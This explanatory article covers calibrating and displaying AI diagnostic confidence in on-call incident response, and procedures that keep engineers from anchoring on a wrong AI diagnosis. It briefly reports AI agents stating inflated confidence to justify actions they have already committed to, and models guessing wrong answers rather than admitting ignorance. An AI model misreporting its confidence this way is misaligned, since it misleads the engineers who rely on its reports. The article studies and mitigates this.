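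A score can also separate right diagnoses from wrong ones while being badly calibrated, and that is easier to fix. If diagnoses marked "95%" are right 90% of the time and those marked "80%" are right 40% of the time, the team can change the labels to 90% and 40%. Relabeling can't fix a score that is unrelated to whether the diagnosis is right. *Anchored Confabulation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a program that looked for hedging words in a model's answer to decide whether the model needed to search for more information. The program's calibration error was moderate, but given one case that needed more searching and one that did not, it would have picked the one that needed it 47.8% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss.

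### Asking the model, or asking it ten times

The simplest way to get a confidence figure is to ask the model for one. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) compared three prompting methods, and with all of them the agents' stated confidence was higher than their success rate. The paper attributes this to agents' tendency to justify an action they have already committed to instead of criticising it. The figures were useful for ranking, but not as probabilities. The paper also cites a survey that observed stated confidence becoming more inflated as an agent's working memory grows, which is a worry for investigations that collect thousands of log lines. Senja and colleagues used the model's own figure in a prototype of ARGUS, then dropped it because it was uncalibrated and varied between runs of the same scenario.

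A team can instead run the analysis several times and count how often the answers agree. If ten runs on the checkout data name B six times, A three times and C once, agreement on B is 60%. Repeated runs are more informative for a model whose answers vary, as GPT-6 Luna's did in the outage benchmark, than for a consistent one, which can make the same mistake every time. If no run can read what the 02:00 release changed, all ten may name B, and their agreement would add almost no evidence that B is correct. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* calls this false consensus and suggests keeping dissenting answers as one remedy.

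An AI system's diagnosis can be right even when its runs disagree. *Evidence-Grounded Ensemble Diagnosis of 802.11 Packet Captures* (2026) describes a tool that diagnoses Wi-Fi faults from recordings of network traffic. The tool combines several signals into a score from 0 to 1, and refers a case to a person if the score is below 0.70 or if most of its runs disagree with its final diagnosis. The final diagnosis was right in 96% of cases, regardless of how well the runs agreed. A low score identified recordings with ambiguous or incomplete evidence, so an engineer who took it as a sign that the answer was wrong would have rejected many correct diagnoses.

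### Comparing the diagnosis with past incidents

Microsoft researchers worked on a more elaborate method in 2023, when models were much worse at diagnosing outages. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *PACE-LM*, asked GPT-4 to judge causes that a model had proposed for cloud incidents at a large company. The causes GPT-4 itself proposed were right 43.4% of the time. The method had four steps:

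1. A search program picked out the most similar of about 98,000 past incidents, typically around 15, with their confirmed causes.
2. GPT-4 wrote several short analyses of whether those incidents contained enough information to judge the new one, then answered yes or no. The share of yes answers was the first score.
3. GPT-4 rated the proposed cause several times against the same past incidents. The average was the second score.
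4. A fitting step used 2,000 other resolved incidents to turn each pair of scores into a confidence figure.

The researchers measured calibration error by grouping diagnoses with similar confidence, finding the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, with larger groups counting for more. The tool that stated 80% and was right 60% of the time would have an error of 0.20. For the causes GPT-4 proposed, both the question about evidence and the fitting step helped:

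| Method | Calibration error |
|---|---|
| Rating of the cause only | 0.261 |
| Rating of the cause only, fitted to resolved incidents | 0.157 |
| Rating and question about evidence, not fitted | 0.118 |
| Rating and question about evidence, fitted | 0.082 |

The question about evidence mattered because GPT-4 tended to rate wrong causes too high and right causes too low when it had little to compare with. It also had to write its analysis before answering. When it didn't, it mostly answered that it did not have enough information, whether or not that was true.

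The error of 0.082 is weak evidence for the method, because a program that gave every diagnosis 43.4% confidence, GPT-4's overall accuracy, would have had an error close to zero. The diagnoses to which the method gave at least 80% confidence are better evidence. People who compared these with the confirmed causes judged 86% of them highly similar, about twice the overall accuracy. That comparison is rough, because Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4 rather than people to judge which diagnoses were correct when they calculated overall accuracy.

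ARGUS, a more recent tool, uses fixed rules instead. Senja and colleagues calculate its confidence label from the share of data requests that succeeded and the number of kinds of background material the tool found, such as a runbook or a similar past incident. If every request succeeds and the tool finds at least two kinds, the label is "Very High". If at least 60% succeed and it finds at least one kind, the label is "High". The rules are easy to understand, but they measure how much evidence the tool obtained, not whether the diagnosis is right.

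In their own test on ten faults they created, ARGUS broadly identified the cause of all ten, but graders marked two diagnoses as only partly correct. Under the rules, those two would get "Very High", while the three diagnoses with failed data requests, all graded fully correct, would get only "High". Ten cases are too few to prove that the label is useless, but a flawed diagnosis could easily get "Very High" in the checkout incident too. If every request to the database succeeded, a runbook on connection shortages matched the alert, and a similar past incident turned up, the tool could label B "Very High" without having looked at the release.

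### Recalibrating on resolved cases

The team can replace a raw score from any source with the tool's past accuracy at similar scores. The team groups resolved incidents by raw score, calculates the share of correct diagnoses in each group, and shows that share for new diagnoses with similar scores. In the first example, responders would see 60% instead of 80%.

The main difficulty is getting enough cases. If 60 of 100 diagnoses were right, the tool's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 50% to 70%, but if three of five were right, it could be as low as 15% or as high as 95%. The team can get larger groups by pooling similar alerts, although this may hide a type of incident that the tool diagnoses badly. The record also goes out of date when the team changes the model or the system it monitors. If responders accepted a wrong diagnosis and the postmortem repeated it, the record will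 count that diagnosis as right.

### How often leading models guess

A tool can only hold back a weak diagnosis if the model, or the software around it, recognises when the evidence is missing. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge by an independent testing firm, measures how often models give a wrong answer when they should have admitted that they did not know. The firm calls this the hallucination rate and calculates it as:

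wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol had rates of 59% and 55% at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The lowest rate on the firm's leaderboard is 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. If each model answered 70 of 100 questions correctly, GPT-6.2 Astra would give wrong answers to about 18 of the other 30, and each Gemini model to about one.

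The guessing rate leaves out the questions a model got right, so a model with a high rate can still answer most questions correctly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the test, at 79%, and the highest net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong), at 67. These figures imply that it answered about 12% of the questions wrong, so it guessed on more than half of those it could not answer correctly. A model can keep its guessing rate low by often declining to answer. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%, the lowest after the two Gemini models.

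The test covers factual recall, whereas an incident tool can look things up, so these rates do not predict how often the tool will guess at a cause. They do give a team reason not to rely on the model to indicate when it lacks an answer, and the software around the model can help. When ARGUS finds no runbook or similar incident, its prompt still includes the heading, followed by "(none available)", and its instructions require the model to write "Unknown" when evidence is missing. A separate check rejects any report that lacks the minimum evidence for that type of alert. For a container that keeps crashing, the model must have looked at both the container's state and its logs. The checkout team could add a similar check that stops the tool from naming a cause for a connection shortage until it has read the recent releases.

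### What people do with percentages, words and colours

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) observed how experts responded to confidence percentages under pressure. They held two quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players teamed up with 16 AI systems. On the questions that teams answered together, players first agreed on their own answer, then saw answers from two AI systems, each with a confidence percentage and an explanation.

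When players revised their guesses, they mentioned a confidence score in only 2.2% of decisions. Those decisions were right 52.3% of the time, compared with 92.4% for decisions that relied on the players' own knowledge. In one case, an AI system gave carbon as the element midway between boron and fluorine, with 93% confidence, while another gave nitrogen with 87%. The team had already said nitrogen and correctly kept it. In another case, one system supported the players' answer with 95% confidence, but they switched to a rival answer given with 80% because its explanation cited the text of the question, and the rival answer was right.

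Different developers had built the AI systems, so a stated confidence of 93% did not mean the same thing across systems. A team with a single outage tool avoids this problem until the tool's model changes. The systems also used older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and players' stated reasons may not have been their real ones.

Words such as "High" avoid false precision but leave people to decide what the words refer to. Of the six engineers who spoke to Senja and colleagues, two found the ARGUS label useful as a sign of how complete the evidence was. Three either ignored it under stress or considered it harmful. Senja and colleagues think the critics wanted to know whether the diagnosis was right, which the label did not measure. Several engineers suggested letting gaps in the evidence lower the label, but never letting anything raise it above what the evidence supports.

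Colours can make nearly equal values look very different. The red triangles in the X-ray experiment seem to have done this at their 60% cut-off, and a checkout message that turned from amber to red at 60% could do the same.

A wrong diagnosis given at 95% confidence would presumably mislead more people than the same diagnosis at 60%. *ADMITBench* (2026), a proposed method for testing AI advice in industrial plants, warns that very confident errors can contribute to automation bias, while people may ignore correct advice that comes with low confidence. One of the ARGUS engineers also worried about early, confident diagnoses. The quiz suggests that experts can resist a confident error when they have relevant knowledge of their own. In one round, an AI system interrupted a question with "Willy Wonka" at 90% confidence when the answer was Christ, and its team immediately asked to silence it.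 That error was much less plausible than "the database" at 02:10, however. Gor and colleagues also did not vary the confidence attached to the same wrong answer, so their study cannot show how much more persuasive a higher number would have been.

### Warnings about errors

Stating how often the AI is wrong may work better than stating how often it is right, but the evidence is mixed. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, ran three experiments in which people classified pictures of tissue as positive or negative for an invented disease. The correct answer depended on whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI's recommendation appeared above each of the first 60 pictures and was wrong on ten, all with nearly the same mix of colours. People then classified 25 more pictures without the AI.

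In the first experiment, with 175 students, one group learned that 20% of the recommendations were wrong, another that 80% were correct, and a third received neither figure. The third experiment, with 243 people recruited online, tested a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes.

| Experiment and group | Errors where the AI was wrong | Errors on the same kind of picture afterwards |
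|---|---|---|
| First: told 20% wrong | 13% | 7% |
| First: told 80% correct | 20% | 13% |
| First: told neither | 29% | 19% |
| Third: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| Third: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| Third: warning, but no AI advice | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing the risk of error works better than stressing accuracy. In the first experiment, the group told how often the AI was wrong did better on average than the group told how often it was right, but the difference was not statistically significant. The group told "20% wrong" did significantly better than the group given no figure, but only in the second half of the pictures with AI advice. The second and third experiments did not compare the two ways of stating accuracy.

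The general warning cut errors from about 30% to 17% in the second experiment but had little effect in the third, which used the same warning and nearly the same procedure. In the third experiment, people who didn't get the AI's wrong advice made errors on only 4% of these pictures, so most of the mistakes in the other two groups came from following advice that visibly contradicted the picture.

Earlier studies that Vicente and Matute review also had conflicting results. In one, people relied on an aid differently when its accuracy was given as "80% correct" instead of "20% incorrect". In another, there was no such difference, but giving people either figure made them more cautious than giving them none.

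The results may be weak because people cannot tell from an overall error rate which recommendations to doubt. Students who received no figure estimated that the AI was wrong 22% of the time, close to the true 17%, yet they followed its wrong advice more often than the other groups did. The AI's errors all involved one kind of picture, and an outage tool may likewise be reliable except when a release is the cause. The warning "wrong in 36 of 60 similar alerts when it could not read the release" would help the checkout engineer more than "AI can make mistakes".

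People may also react too weakly to a tool's record. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, while anyone who expected the same success rate to continue, and cared only about average winnings, would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. Bids therefore fell by only 6 cents instead of 20. This may be partly because participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves and doubted that they could do it well. Participants had seen the tool's attempts, and an engineer who only reads "60%" in a message may react even less.

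### Withholding weak diagnoses

If engineers pay too little attention to the number, the team can act on it for them by withholding diagnoses that are more likely to waste time than to save it. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* gives a general formula for the confidence above which a model should answer:

(value of not answering − value of a wrong answer) / (value of a right answer − value of a wrong answer)

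If the value is time saved, the formula gives the break-even accuracy, which is 50% with the illustrative times. The team can now apply that threshold to each diagnosis instead of to the whole tool.

If the tool withheld all 60 weak diagnoses in the earlier table, the engineer would lose the 24 that were right. She may also take the silence to mean that the tool checked everything and found nothing wrong. The message should therefore state that the tool has withheld a diagnosis, and why.

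### A display rule for the checkout incident

Suppose the tool's accuracy depends on whether it could read what recent releases had changed. It was right in 36 of 40 similar alerts when it could, but in 24 of 60 when it knew only that a release had happened. The 60% beside B at 02:10 combines both situations, and the team should use the record for the one the engineer is in.

| Situation at 02:10 | The tool's record | What the engineer sees when causes are due |
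|---|---|---|
| The tool can read the 02:00 release | Right in 36 of 40 | The ranked causes, with "wrong in 4 of 40 similar alerts" |
| The tool knows about the release but cannot read it | Right in 24 of 60 | "Cause withheld: wrong in 36 of 60 similar alerts. Could not read the 02:00 release." |
| No past incident is comparable | None | "No comparable incident on record", with no percentage |

In every case she gets the data and the list of recent changes at once, as the timing rule requires. If the tool can read the release, it will probably put A first anyway. If it can't, the message directs her to the release, whereas a confident diagnosis of B would have discouraged her from opening it.

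The cut-off does not have to be exact. Showing a diagnosis with a 51% chance of being right saves less than a minute on average, so a small error near the cut-off makes little difference. Errors can be larger when the AI's accuracy is estimated from only a few incidents. For example, 24 right diagnoses out of 60 are consistent with a true accuracy of about 28% to 53%. Withholding the diagnosis adds less than three minutes to the average incident if the true accuracy is 53%, while showing it adds about 20 minutes if the true accuracy is 28%. With these times, the team could lose more time by showing a doubtful diagnosis than by withholding it.

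Deciding whether an incident is new is hard because a search program can always return the nearest matches, however poor. ARGUS excludes past incidents below a set level of similarity, but Senja and colleagues note that unrelated Kubernetes alerts use much the same words. For example, a rush of customers last year and a leak tonight could both produce an alert about exhausted connections. The checkout team could require incidents to match on more than wording, such as the traffic level and whether a release came just before. The tool could also check whether the past incidents contain enough information to judge this one, as Zhang and colleagues' method does.

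If nothing matches, the tool should not show a percentage, because the only percentage available would be the model's own estimate. If the engineer has no ideas after the four-minute limit, the tool can list possible causes as untested suggestions, each with a check that would rule it out.

Incidents that are new to the engineer but familiar to the tool should be treated differently. Engineers who tried ARGUS estimated that it would save them 20 to 30 minutes on faults in an unfamiliar messaging system, compared with two to five minutes on routine faults. ARGUS could draw on a background file about the messaging system. A new member of the checkout team should therefore see a diagnosis with a strong record even if the fault is new to her, although she will be less able to tell when the diagnosis is wrong.

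## Running the investigation once the AI has given its diagnosis

Once the checkout engineer has read that the database (B) is the most likely cause, changing the display can no longer protect her from anchoring, and the outcome depends on how she and her colleagues investigate. Medical trials suggest that reconsidering the same evidence helps only a little, while new evidence or a second person may help more. A good procedure therefore consists mostly of checks that gather new evidence and conversations with colleagues.

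### Seven steps

| Step | What the checkout engineer does | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Record the AI's claim as a hypothesis | Writes "AI suggests the database. Seen: no free connections. Unknown: what used them up" | Keeps the observation separate from the explanation |
| Name what would count against it | Writes "Doubtful if connections rose while traffic stayed flat" | Makes an awkward result harder to explain away later |
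| Run the cheapest discriminating check | Compares the two graphs, then undoes the 02:00 release on one machine | Gives a result that differs between the causes |
| Set a time to reconsider | Sets an alarm for five minutes | Interrupts a search that has become too narrow |
| Assign one person to an alternative | Asks a colleague to check the payment provider | Keeps another cause under investigation |
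| Tell newcomers the observations first | Describes the errors and graphs before mentioning B | Lets them form their own idea |
| Hand over open hypotheses as open | Lists what nobody has yet ruled out | Stops a guess from turning into a fact between shifts |

The responder runs the quickest checks first because orders are failing while she investigates. Comparing two graphs takes seconds. Undoing the release on one machine takes a few minutes but gives a much clearer result.

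### Thinking again and looking again

The first two steps resemble deliberate reflection, a method from medical training. As *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* describes it, a physician gives a diagnosis, then lists the findings that support it, those that contradict it, and those she would expect but does not see. She then does the same for alternative diagnoses. Two reviews the paper cites rank the method among the most effective ways to improve diagnosis.

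Even so, such methods have small effects. *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (2022) combined 29 experiments on tools meant to improve clinical reasoning, with 2,732 participants. After the reviewers removed three experiments in which people had trained with the tool beforehand, the average gain in accuracy was 0.20 standard deviations. At that size, about 58% of people using a tool would do better than the average person without one.

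Some trials found no gain from considering alternative diagnoses. Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018), in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, gave 186 students four written cases. Students who wrote down their first impression were right 47% of the time, compared with 42% for those who also had to work through two alternatives and 41% for those who had to work through six, though these differences could be due to chance. Reflection led students to correct a wrong diagnosis 30 times and to replace a right one with a wrong one 40 times.

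The students who reflected were more likely to have the right diagnosis among their candidates, and did in about 70% of cases, but they had no further evidence to help them choose it. Asking for six alternatives instead of two did not make the right one more likely to appear, and students asked for six came up with only three on average. One or two alternatives are probably enough for an on-call engineer.

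Looking for contrary evidence has no proven advantage over other kinds of rethinking. In *Think Twice*, physicians diagnosed difficult cases, then reconsidered them. Their accuracy rose from 22% to 26%, and the gain did not depend on whether they had looked for evidence against their diagnosis, for it, both, or neither. Writing down what would count against B is therefore useful mainly because it helps the engineer choose which check to run.

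An experiment with a heart simulator supports the emphasis on running a check. Medical residents examined the simulator, then received a checklist of the main parts of a heart examination. The checklist improved their diagnoses only if they could examine the simulator again, according to *Do you have to re-examine to reconsider your diagnosis?* (2013), a summary on AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site.

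### Two kinds of checklist

A general checklist for careful thinking did not measurably improve diagnosis in one trial. *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) reports a test of a checklist called SLOW, which prompts users to consider whether they are sure, what is lacking, whether the opposite could be true and what the worst case is. Among 76 medical students and doctors, those with the checklist solved an average of 2.8 of ten cases, compared with 3.1 for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors who tried the tool in separate interviews liked it, but it did not significantly slow people down in the trial, so some may have just clicked through it. The result is also less certain because about three-quarters of the people who started the trial gave answers too incomplete to use.

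A specific checklist names possible causes. In *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021) asked 90 medical students in Berlin to diagnose six simulated patients with breathlessness. The students could order any of 30 tests. Some had to write down every diagnosis they considered, and others also had a list of 17 possible diagnoses.

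| Help given | Right diagnoses | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 2 min 59 s |
| Prompt to write down alternatives | 53% | 3 min 28 s |
| Prompt and a list containing the right diagnosis | 75% | 3 min 52 s |
| Prompt and a list without the right diagnosis | 43% | 4 min 20 s |

Only the list that contained the right diagnosis raised accuracy significantly, but students with either list were about ten points more confident on a 100-point scale. The lists did not change how many tests students ordered. Every group ordered most of the 30 tests, whereas an engineer could not run most of the possible checks during an outage.

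A checklist for outages is less likely to omit the cause if its entries are broad. The entry "What changed in the last hour?" covers the 02:00 release and many faults nobody has seen before, while "slow query" covers only one fault.

### A set time to reconsider

*Implementation of diagnostic pauses in the ambulatory setting* (2018) describes a pilot in which primary-care clinicians received a prompt to reconsider when a patient returned to urgent care within two weeks. They responded to 82 of 135 prompts, and 13% of the prompts led them to report a new action. The pilot had no comparison group, so some of those actions might have happened anyway. The clinicians said the pauses were brief, but they would have preferred them in real time and for higher-risk patients.

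When a patient comes back, it is a sign that the first diagnosis may have been wrong. Likewise, the checkout engineer should reconsider whenever errors return after a repair, as well as when her alarm goes off. She can then ask whether any check so far could have come out differently if B were wrong. If none could, she has not yet tested B, even if she has looked at many graphs.

### Real disagreement and devil's advocates

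*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) reports an experiment with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups everyone had favoured the same option beforehand, and in others one member had favoured a different one. Some groups also used a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to argue against the group's preferred view. Real disagreement did more than the devil's advocate to prevent a one-sided search for information. In a review of their research on groups, Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) likewise conclude that a devil's advocate reduces confirmation bias, but less than real disagreement does.

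The checkout team should therefore assign the alternative to someone who already doubts B, if anyone does. If everyone favours B, one of them can still investigate something else. That person should run a check as well as argue a case, because even a half-hearted sceptic who opens the release log will see the 02:00 release.

An AI could also argue against the diagnosis. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), some junior group members said that an AI devil's advocate made them feel less alone in disagreeing. Senior members found it less useful over time. These are participants' impressions, but they suggest such a tool could help teams like the nuclear crew whose supervisor did not act on repeated suggestions to test the second generator.

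### Briefing colleagues and handing over

The best evidence for involving a colleague comes from a trial in six French emergency departments, reported in *Effect of Systematic Physician Cross-checking on Reducing Adverse Events* (2018). Three times a day, physicians briefly presented their cases to each other and received feedback. Of 840 patients treated during the cross-checking periods, 6.4% had an adverse event, compared with 10.7% of 840 patients treated under normal practice. Most of the reduction was in near misses. Preventable serious events fell by 29%, but that could be due to chance.

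Cross-checking sessions between emergency physicians took a median of nine minutes for about seven patients, or a little over a minute per patient, according to HospiMedica's *Cross Checking Between ED Physicians Reduces Harm*. An engineer could spare that much time during most outages. But the trial counted errors of every kind, so it does not show how much of the benefit came from correcting a wrong first diagnosis.

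How the engineer describes the problem to a newcomer may matter too. *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning* found that changing how a case was framed affected whether emergency physicians identified a particular diagnosis, while time pressure did not. In the Veterans Affairs study, a triage note that mentioned heart failure also seems to have made doctors slower to look for a clot. The engineer should therefore tell the newcomer "checkout errors since 02:10, connections full and rising since 02:00, traffic flat", and ask what he thinks before she mentions the database. If he also suspects the database, his agreement is better evidence than if she had suggested it.

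The same reasoning applies to handovers, though the evidence is less direct. The next shift can work out what to do from a note like "Limit raised, errors stopped, cause of the rise unknown, release log not checked", whereas "Database problem, limit raised" gives them only a diagnosis to believe. The note should also list any checks still pending, because two of the nuclear crews sent someone to take samples and never asked for the results.

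### Teaching people about biases

Teaching engineers about anchoring may not prevent it. Norman finds little evidence that learning to recognise particular biases reduces diagnostic errors. Mamede and colleagues report that courses on reasoning have made doctors more aware of bias, but that error rates did not change when researchers measured them. An engineer who has learned about anchoring still has to notice it while she is busy, and B will seem reasonable to her.

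Knowledge of look-alike diseases may do more to protect doctors, as Al Essa and colleagues argue. The trial in which Brazilian residents spent two hours comparing similar diseases supports this, as does a study from the Netherlands, *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*. In the Dutch study, 62 residents diagnosed four cases that resembled diseases they had just seen. Those who knew more about the findings that separate the diseases gave an average of 0.35 biased diagnoses, compared with 0.97 for those who knew less. The researchers did not assign residents to know more or less, so other differences between the residents may have contributed.

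The protection is also narrow. The Brazilian residents who had studied a group of diseases did better than the others on cases designed to mislead them, but not on similar cases without the misleading example beforehand, where they scored 36% and the others 41%. A software team could use the same method by comparing a connection leak, a customer rush and a slow query, and listing which graphs tell them apart. Each family of similar faults would need its own session, so the team should start with the faults that wake people most often.

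### Tired, alone or under pressure to explain

Tired responders are more likely to skip the procedure, and that is when they need it most. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* notes that stress and tiredness can impair thinking, and recommends checklists because they reduce reliance on memory. The steps should therefore appear in the incident channel as blanks to fill in. A tired engineer can still type anything into them, so the team should make sure that at least the check gets done.

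An engineer working alone at night may also have nobody to assign to an alternative diagnosis. Emergency departments have the same problem, because one physician often manages a patient alone. *Cross-checking to reduce adverse events resulting from medical errors* (Freund, Rousseau and colleagues, 2015) gives this as a reason for its trial. The engineer can spend her next five minutes on another cause herself, or start a second AI analysis that has not seen the first. She should also have a rule for when to wake a colleague, such as when errors return after a repair, because otherwise she may put it off out of politeness.

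Customers and managers will soon want to know what went wrong. Frey and Schulz-Hardt report that groups favour information that supports a preliminary decision they have made, and that commitment strengthens this effect in groups whose members already agree. A public statement that the database failed is a strong commitment, and whoever wrote it will have to retract it if the release was to blame. The team can post on the status page that checkouts are failing and that it is undoing a recent change, without naming a cause.

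### Responsibility for overruling the AI

Blame can also undermine the procedure. An engineer who follows a wrong diagnosis can point to the AI's message, but if she overrules a correct one, the mistake is hers alone. Following the AI may therefore be safer for her even when she doubts it.

Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested whether rules about responsibility change how physicians use AI advice. They analysed results from 96 licensed physicians, 24 in each of four groups. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases adapted from China's medical licensing exam, then saw a diagnosis and explanation from GPT-5.2. If the two diagnoses differed, the physician could revise their own.

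| Rule about responsibility | Final diagnoses that were right |
|---|---|
| None | 59.2% |
| The physician is fully responsible | 59.6% |
| The physician and the AI's developers share responsibility equally | 49.6% |
| Responsibility depends on the situation, with reminders when physician and AI disagree | 71.7% |

The 12.5-point gain in the last group was statistically significant. The drop with equal responsibility was not significant, but physicians in that group were significantly worse at judging their own accuracy. Making the physician fully responsible had almost no effect, so a manager should not expect better diagnoses from telling engineers that they will answer for every mistake.

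The groups were about equally accurate before they saw the AI's advice. After seeing it, physicians with shared responsibility and physicians with reminders both changed their diagnoses more often than the other two groups, but only those with reminders became more accurate. Liu and Wu suggest that shared responsibility made people less careful, but they did not measure how responsible anyone felt. Each group with a rule also saw its own prompt before submitting a final answer, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the reminder's timing from the effect of its wording. The result needs repeating because each group had 24 people. Physicians might also start to ignore the reminders after a few months.

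A reminder triggered by disagreement would also miss the most important mistake at checkout. The engineer and the tool may both wrongly settle on B because they both see a full database. The team therefore needs to run the check that distinguishes between the diagnoses even when everyone agrees. After the incident, the team should judge the engineer's decision to follow or overrule the tool by what she could see at the time.

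### Eight on-call engineers with an AI agent

The closest thing to a field test of AI-assisted on-call work is *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025). For 17 weeks, an AI agent commented on 232 incident tickets at an online data reporting service with eight on-call engineers. Its first comment arrived after a median of 36 seconds. The comment gave a root cause with a confidence label, the evidence and recommended actions, based on the team's runbooks, logs and past tickets. After an incident, the agent suggested improvements to the runbooks.

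D'Antonio and Xie did not design the study to measure anchoring. They had no control group, and the ticketing system did not record how long a diagnosis took. The average time to resolve an automatic alert fell from 12.9 days in the third week to less than a day in the eighth, but it was more than eight days in two weeks of the second phase. Many other things affect resolution time.

Different engineers who saw the same suggestions tended to settle on similar solutions. D'Antonio and Xie count this as a benefit because it made the team's response more predictable, and it probably is one when the runbook is right. But anchoring would also lead engineers to similar solutions. In another incident, a faulty internal library caused a failure that no runbook covered, and the agent offered a loosely related runbook about dependencies. The poor suggestion did not stop the engineer from solving the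 problem by intuition. However, a suggestion that obviously doesn't fit is easier to reject than B, which fits most of what the checkout engineer can see.

They also advise against letting the agent read its own feedback, because wrong feedback could lead it to "convince itself to suggest bad solutions". The checkout engineer therefore has another reason to record B as a hypothesis. If the ticket lists the database as the cause, the tool may cite it as a precedent next time.

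### The checkout incident minute by minute

Suppose the tool posts B as soon as the alert fires, with no warning about its accuracy. The times below are invented, and the two versions differ only in what the responders do.

| Time | Without the procedure | With the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | Checkouts fail, and the tool blames the database | The same |
| 02:12 | The engineer sees that the connections are full and writes "confirmed, it's the DB" | She writes down B as a hypothesis and notes that flat traffic would count against it |
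| 02:14 | She looks up how to raise the connection limit | She compares the graphs: connections have risen since 02:00, but traffic is flat |
| 02:15 | She prepares the change | She undoes the release on one machine, restarts a second without undoing it, and sets an alarm for 02:20 |
| 02:16 | She is still preparing it | A colleague joins, hears the observations first, and takes the payment provider |
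| 02:20 | She doubles the limit, and the errors stop | Connections are steady on the first machine and rising on the second; the provider is working |
| 02:25 | The status page reports a database problem, now fixed | The team has undone the release everywhere, and the errors have stopped |
| 02:30 | The leak uses up the new connections, and the errors return | She hands over: "Release undone, connections steady. Open: why it leaked" |
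| 02:35 | She calls a database specialist about "a capacity problem", and they look for slow queries | |
| 02:50 | They restart the client programs, which closes the leaked connections and stops the errors | |
| 03:10 | The errors return, and she hands over with "DB capacity, restart if needed" | |
| 03:30 | The next engineer notices that connections climb after every restart, and opens the release log | |
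| 03:40 | He undoes the release, and the errors stop for good | |

Checkouts fail for 15 minutes with the procedure, and for 60 minutes of a 90-minute incident without it. Each temporary repair makes B look right for a while.

The example favours the procedure because B is wrong and the team can easily undo the release. If the database really did need a higher limit, the engineer without the procedure would end the incident at 02:20. The engineer with it would start preparing that change only after her check and finish at about 02:28. With these times, the procedure adds eight minutes when the tool is right and saves 75 when it is wrong, so it shortens incidents on average if the tool is wrong more than about one time in ten. She can avoid most of the delay by raising the limit while the check runs, as long as she compares the connection counts on the two machines and does not assume B is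 right because the errors stop.

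## Testing a team and its tool for anchoring

To find out whether its procedure and display work, the checkout team has to see what engineers do when the tool is wrong. Most organisations already record how often engineers accept an AI's suggestions and how long incidents last, but a wrong diagnosis can waste an hour without showing up in either figure.

### What acceptance rates and average times hide

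*AI in the SRE Loop*, a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, gives an unsourced figure that engineers accept 89% of AI-proposed repairs. According to the post, this could mean either that the proposals are accurate or that engineers under pressure approve them without looking. Engineers would accept 89% if the tool were right 89% of the time and they accepted every correct proposal and rejected every wrong one. They would also accept 89% if the tool were right only 60% of the time and they accepted every correct proposal and nearly three-quarters of the wrong ones.

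An engineer may distrust the tool and still follow it because she is short of time, so asking engineers whether they trust it is not enough to test for anchoring. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat over-reliance as a behavior rather than a feeling.

A drop in average incident length can also hide the harm done by wrong hypotheses. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that when Google compared incidents with and without an AI-generated hypothesis, the hypothesis cut the average time to mitigation by 10%. They do not give separate results for right and wrong hypotheses. Suppose that incidents average 60 minutes without the AI, and that its hypothesis is right 80% of the time. If a right hypothesis shortens an incident to 45 minutes and a wrong one lengthens it to 90, the average still falls by 10%, to 54 minutes.

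In a small team, the average may not even show whether incidents are getting shorter. In the last four weeks of D'Antonio and Xie's study, the team had only one customer ticket a week, so the weekly "average" went from 18 days to 21, then 6, then 1. Davidovič's *Incident Metrics in SRE* uses simulated incidents to show that average recovery times are a poor basis for decisions or for judging trends, though companies often use them to evaluate a new product.

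### Five measures for a named cause

The team can't calculate the weight of advice for a diagnosis such as "the database," because the measure requires numerical estimates. The team can instead count what responders do and time how long they take.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Excess adoption | Share of responders who adopt the AI's wrong diagnosis, minus the share who reach the same diagnosis without AI | Causes stated in chat, and repairs attempted |
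| Causes considered | Number of different causes a responder names or checks before the first repair | Chat, and pages opened |
| Time to the first discriminating check | Minutes from the alert to the first check that could tell the leading causes apart | Database queries, page visits and commands |
| Detour | Minutes from adopting a wrong diagnosis to abandoning it | Incident timeline |
| Rejection of correct diagnoses | Share of responders who have not adopted the AI's correct diagnosis after 15 minutes | Chat, and repairs attempted |

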